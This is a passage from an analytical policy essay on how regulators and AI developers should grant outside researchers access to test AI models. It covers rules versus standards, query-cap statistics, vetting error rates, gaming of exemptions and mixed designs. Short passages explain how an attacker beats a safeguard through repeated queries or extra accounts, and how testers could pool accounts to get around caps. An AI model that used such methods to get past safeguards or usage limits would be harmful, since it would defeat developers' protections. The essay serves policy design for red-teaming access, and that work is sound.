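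| EU access to platforms' internal data | Researchers a regulator approves (J) | Services with 45 million EU users (N) | Research on systemic risks (J) | Analysing internal data (C) | Data the project needs (J) | Terms for each project (J); 80 working days to decide (N) |
| EU Code on outside evaluators | Evaluators the developer accepts (J) | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations (N) | Four systemic risks (C) | Testing at a depth that suits the risk (J) | Enough time (J), with 20 working days as a guide (N) | No intentional misuse (J); publication delay of at most 30 working days (N) |
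| Anthropic's Red Team tier | Organisations that pass vetting (J) | Their own, or with permission (C) | Authorised security work (J) | Attacks, but not ransomware (C) | 75 users (N) | Background checks, controlled devices (C) |

Few of the numbers limit researchers. The thresholds of 45 million users and 10²⁵ operations determine which companies have duties, and the deadline of 80 working days applies to the regulator. Only the rate limits and the 75-user limit restrict how much testing researchers can do. Britain's figure of 300 is not in the table because it is not a legal cap. Judgements are most common in the column on purposes, since good faith cannot be measured with a number.

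### Rules and standards

In legal terms, a rule is a limit that the lawmaker fixes in advance, and a standard is one that a judge or official fills in afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the work that each requires. A rule usually takes more work to write, because the lawmaker has to decide its content beforehand. A standard takes more work to use, because people have to predict how it will apply to them before they act, and an adjudicator then has to apply it to what they did.

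Whether a fixed limit or case-by-case decisions take less staff time therefore depends on the number of cases. Suppose a regulator needs 200 days of staff time to work out a sound limit on queries, and one day to judge a single project. The limit saves staff time once more than 200 projects apply. Perhaps only a handful of bodies will ever run British tests of child abuse images, so a detailed rule for them might never save staff time.

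Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires. British security researchers told The Record that a police officer's informal assurance is no basis for building a business, getting professional insurance or instructing colleagues. Industry bodies said that some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. The written American charging policy is clearer, but it is still a standard. In *Hacking the CFAA* (Bradbury, 2022), the defence lawyer Dan Gelb read it as an effort to concentrate on "bright-line violations", meaning breaches that are clearly not research. That focus helps researchers who stay well within the law more than those who have to work near its limits.

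A fixed limit can treat similar cases differently when they fall on either side of it. A job site with 44 million users in the EU has no duty to give researchers its internal data, while one with 45 million does, although the two probably pose much the same risk to applicants. A regulator who judged each site could treat them alike, but judging each case takes time. The Dutch team that asked for TikTok's data, for example, waited about 80 working days before being refused.

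Kaplow pointed out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate matters. A rule could be a long table of query allowances for different kinds of test, published in advance, rather than a single number for everyone. Case-by-case scoping can also happen beforehand. When a regulator approves a project before it starts, an official weighs the individual case, as under a standard, but the researcher knows the answer before acting, as under a rule. The drawback is that someone must examine every project, including the harmless ones, whereas a prosecutor applying the American policy looks only at conduct that someone has complained about.

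*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops Kaplow's assumption that the regulator can find out what compliance costs. In its model, the regulator announces a vague requirement, watches what firms do, infers how expensive compliance is, and then sets the level that all firms must meet. This often works well with many small firms because no single firm can change what the regulator infers, but a firm that is large relative to its market can. For example, if adding capital later would be very expensive, a single bank subject to a capital requirement can start with little, expecting that the regulator will not then insist on more. In that case, the regulator would have done better to set a fixed amount at the outset.

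AI development, like banking, has a few large firms. Because the EU's Code only suggests 20 working days for outside tests, a leading developer could allow ten, release its AI system, and expect the Commission's AI Office to hesitate before ordering new tests on a product that millions of people already use. A firm minimum would prevent this. This is only a prediction, based on a model of banks, and nobody has yet reported a case among AI companies.

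In other areas the same analysis favours case-by-case judgement. Kotowski and colleagues found that standards do relatively better when the regulator is very unsure what to require. Common practice on letting test agents use the internet changed within weeks in the summer of 2026, so a statute passed in June that made the old practice a fixed rule would have been out of date by the autumn.

Case-by-case decisions have a reputation for favouring insiders, but fixed categories can favour them too. The academics who proposed a safe harbour had the impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped applicants. Jen Ellis objected to the planned British defence partly because, as The Record reports it, tying protection to professional roles or certificates would favour big companies. Favouritism written into a category has an effect even when the officials who apply it are unbiased.

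### What a query cap does to a test

Queries are the easiest thing to limit with a number, and statistics can show in advance what a given limit prevents. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of questions from one group of users, and a tester suspects that it does so more often for another group. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level), and an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of queries for each group is then approximately

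n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harmful answers and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the two requirements. If the second group's rate is 12%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,840 queries per group. If it is 11%, the tester needs about 14,750 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the work.

If 30,000 queries produce no failures, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 10,000 queries. If the model failed once in 10,000 queries on average, the chance of seeing no failures in that many queries would be about 5%.

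| Test | Queries needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 10% to 12% | 7,680 (3,840 per group) | 8 days |
| Detect a rise from 10% to 11% | 29,500 (14,750 per group) | 30 days |
| Rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, with no failure | 30 days |

A tester with only one day could send 500 queries per group, enough to reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 16%. If 1,000 queries produced no failures, the tester could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 330. A daily cap makes the larger tests slow, but a cap on the total, such as 10,000 queries per researcher, would make two of the three tests impossible.

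Testing for thirty days can be a problem because the developer may change the model or its filters partway through, and the results would then average over two systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks for this reason. Testing for rare failures can also take longer than planned. Even if the model fails only once in 100,000 queries, the tester has about a one-in-four chance of seeing a failure in 30,000. With one failure, the same claim needs about 47,400 queries.

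Better study design can reduce the number of queries needed. With matched pairs like those of Gao and colleagues, and answers that differ in about 6% of pairs, a tester could detect a gap of two percentage points with about 1,175 pairs, or 2,350 queries, which takes three days under the cap. But a tester who collects questions from real users cannot match them as closely. A single cap therefore gives one researcher plenty of queries and severely restricts another who is studying a gap of the same size.

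The cap hinders an attacker less than a researcher, because the attacker needs only one success. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker sending 1,000 queries a day would get through after ten days on average. A researcher working at the same rate would need thirty days without a failure to show that the safeguard fails less often than that. If the safeguard fails once in a hundred attempts, the attacker is almost certain to succeed on the first day. An attacker may also open more accounts in breach of the terms, which an honest researcher would hesitate to do.

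The cost of computing is a better justification for caps, and the Register of Copyrights raised it when she considered opening chatbot servers to researchers. This cost is a reason to charge for large tests or give researchers a budget, and that reason applies equally to any heavy user.

This arithmetic could also be used to set limits that are neither arbitrary nor subject to a reviewer's whim. A researcher would state the smallest difference worth detecting, the significance level and the statistical power, and a published formula would determine the number of queries allowed. In Kaplow's terms this is still a rule, but a more detailed one than a flat cap. The reviewer would mainly judge whether the chosen difference matters. A researcher who asked for half a million queries to find a gap of a tenth of a point would have to explain why a gap that small is important.

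### Choosing people by number or by review

It is harder to set a fair limit on the number of people than on the number of queries. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a version of a model with weaker safeguards, and 10 of them are malicious. Reviewers approve 95% of the 990 genuine applicants, or about 940 people, and mistakenly approve 10% of the malicious ones, or one person. The alternative is a cap that admits 300 genuine applicants and no malicious ones.

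Review then admits about 640 more testers and one more attacker than the cap. The cap is the better choice only if that attacker would do more than about 640 times as much harm as an average extra tester would do good. These numbers are invented, and the threshold changes a good deal when they do.

| Assumption | Extra genuine testers under review | Expected attackers under review | Harm per attacker above which the cap wins |
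|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 640 | 1 | 640 testers' benefit |
| Reviewers approve half the malicious applicants | 640 | 5 | 128 |
| 100 of the 1,000 applicants are malicious | 555 | 10 | about 56 |
| Reviewers approve only 60% of the genuine applicants | 294 | 1 | 294 |
| Staff have time to review only 400 applications | 76 | 0.4 | 190 |

The share of malicious applicants causes the largest fall. Developers have some influence over that share, because offering more dangerous capabilities will attract more people who want to misuse them. The last line shows the effect of slow review. With fewer than about 320 decisions, review would admit fewer genuine testers than the cap. The slow start of the EU's scheme for internal data suggests that this could realistically happen.

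The starting case also favors the cap by assuming that all 300 places go to honest people. A cap only limits how many people may enter, so someone still has to choose them. If the developer drew 300 names by lot from the 1,000 applicants, it would admit about 297 genuine testers and three attackers. Review would admit about 640 more genuine testers and two fewer attackers. To keep attackers out under a cap, the developer would have to check applicants, which is much of the review that the cap was meant to avoid.

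Two considerations favour the cap. First, extra testers may repeat each other's work. If those beyond the first 300 find a tenth as much on average, the threshold falls from 640 times an early tester's contribution to 64. Second, the number of attackers who get through may differ from the expected value of one. With ten malicious applicants who each have a 10% chance of getting through, there is about a 35% chance that none does and a 26% chance that at least two do. Someone worried about a single catastrophic attack would care more about the 26% chance than about the average.

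The harm an approved attacker can do depends mostly on what the approval unlocks. Approval to send invented CVs to a hiring chatbot gives an attacker almost nothing, so no plausible figure justifies a cap. With an unfiltered cyber model, one successful attack on a hospital could outweigh a great many ordinary bug reports, but one of the 640 excluded testers might also have found the flaw that the attacker used. Settling the matter would require the reviewers' true error rates, which the developers do not appear to have published.

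### How people game exemptions

Both methods assume that people describe themselves and their work honestly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines what happens when companies have a reason not to. It uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, where a firm keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The EU's AI Act gives firms a motive for this, because complying can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, according to estimates the paper cites, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A firm can therefore save money by finding a lawful way out, while ignoring the Act risks a much larger loss.

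One way to avoid the rules is to use the exemption for systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues point out that it does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could organise a product team's work as research, publish nothing, and later use the results commercially. It could also keep research and product teams close together and avoid asking whether unregulated data or models were passing between them. They add that a firm could use the exemption to hold on to scarce researchers and patents, but this concerns competition more than testing.

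The effect on outside testers would be indirect. If a vendor of hiring software persuaded regulators that its tool was a research project, the Act would not require it to keep the records that equality bodies may request. The Act's related exemption for work done before a product's release does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The scientific research exemption has no such exclusion, so a vendor that tried its tool on real applicants and called this an experiment could at least argue that it was exempt.

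Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists of companies doing this, because the Act is new. They rely on precedents from elsewhere, of which whaling is the best known. The international whaling convention lets governments permit the killing of whales for scientific research, and Japan used this provision to kill about 330 whales a year. Each government issued its own permits and set its own numbers, so the party that benefited from the exemption also decided how far it went. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme, partly because Japan had not shown that its research aims justified the number of whales it planned to kill. American courts have likewise refused to extend patent law's exemption for experiments to activities that earned defendants money.

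The Court's reasoning also applies to AI testing. An outsider can rarely prove what a researcher intends, but can check whether the size of a project fits its stated aim. For example, 30,000 queries is a sensible number for ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but not for checking whether a chatbot answers in French. The check works best at catching applicants who choose an amount first and then make up a purpose.

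People can work around fixed numbers and categories. Yew and colleagues mention that Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of a 2001 car so that it counted as a light truck, which faced lighter environmental rules. A tester under a cap of 1,000 queries a day could similarly ask nine colleagues to open accounts and finish a month's work in three days. Whether this is cheating depends on whether the cap is meant to prevent harm or limit the developer's costs. Ten genuine researchers sharing a bias test do no more harm than one, but the developer pays for ten times as many queries each day. Attaching the allowance to a project with named members would remove the incentive to collect accounts.

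### Mixed designs

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of access, and reviewing requests for more, limits the damage from mistakes in either method. A developer might promise every registered tester 8,000 queries a month for low-risk work, without suspension. That would be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, or to run a matched-pair test of a hiring chatbot three times. Only testers who wanted more would have to apply. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the roughly 50 genuine testers whom reviewers turned away by mistake could still do useful work. But the minimum has to be guaranteed in practice. The EU's route to platforms' public data resembles a minimum, but X turned down nearly all requests under it before the Commission's fine.

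Risk-based tiers, such as Anthropic's three, account for how much more harm an attacker can do with some tools than with others. A well-designed scheme would put tests that need only an ordinary account in the lowest tier and open it to anyone, since an attacker can already buy such an account. Problems arise at the boundaries between tiers, as with the freelancers whom Anthropic's middle tier excludes. Drafters can add other ways for such people to qualify, but each one gives reviewers more to judge.

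Time limits let officials correct mistakes without admitting them. Renewal can be easy when nobody objects, as the American copyright exemptions show. But a three-year term is long for AI, and it ends on the same date whether or not circumstances have changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and that new releases and serious incidents should each trigger a fresh review. The same could apply to an evaluator's access. Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 was in effect an improvised review of this kind. Terms written beforehand could specify which incidents suspend access, for how long, and who decides when it resumes.

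Broad permission with later review suits conduct whose harm is reversible. Portugal's 2025 decree combines fixed limits and case-by-case judgement in one permission. Whether a researcher acted in good faith has to be judged in each case, while the deadline for deleting data is fixed at ten days. According to Computer Weekly, the decree also allows for unanticipated technical overreach with a legitimate purpose in security work. A researcher whose tool goes slightly too far therefore has a better chance of being protected in Portugal than under the reported British plan.

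Later review leaves researchers unsure whether their work meets the conditions. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by offering optional advance opinions. Researchers with unusual projects could ask for one, and everyone else could go ahead under the general conditions. Officials would then spend their time on the hard cases, where Kaplow's analysis suggests that individual judgement is worth the effort.

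Independent vetting bodies would take decisions away from developers, who have an interest in the results. Brundage and colleagues propose an overseer of AI auditors that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. Accreditation would come in tiers, with separate endorsements for specialities. They also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. A similar body could decide which researchers get access, provided that applicants could not shop among several such bodies for a lenient one, or developers for a hostile one.

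Independence does not guarantee good decisions. The UK Cyber Security Council is separate from the companies whose systems researchers scan, yet using its register to decide who qualifies would reportedly exclude nearly the whole sector. The register records professional standing, which is a poor measure of whether somebody can run a careful test. The National Cyber Security Centre declined to tell The Record how many of its staff hold chartered status. The EU's national regulators are also independent, but they have been slow.

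A deadline with a default outcome would deal with delay better than a deadline alone. If a vetting body had not decided within 80 working days, an applicant for low-risk access could receive it automatically, subject to later review, while an applicant for an unfiltered model would keep waiting. The default would depend on how much harm a wrong approval could do. It would also give the vetting body a reason to decide harmless applications quickly, which are probably the majority, and spend its time on the few that could cause serious damage.
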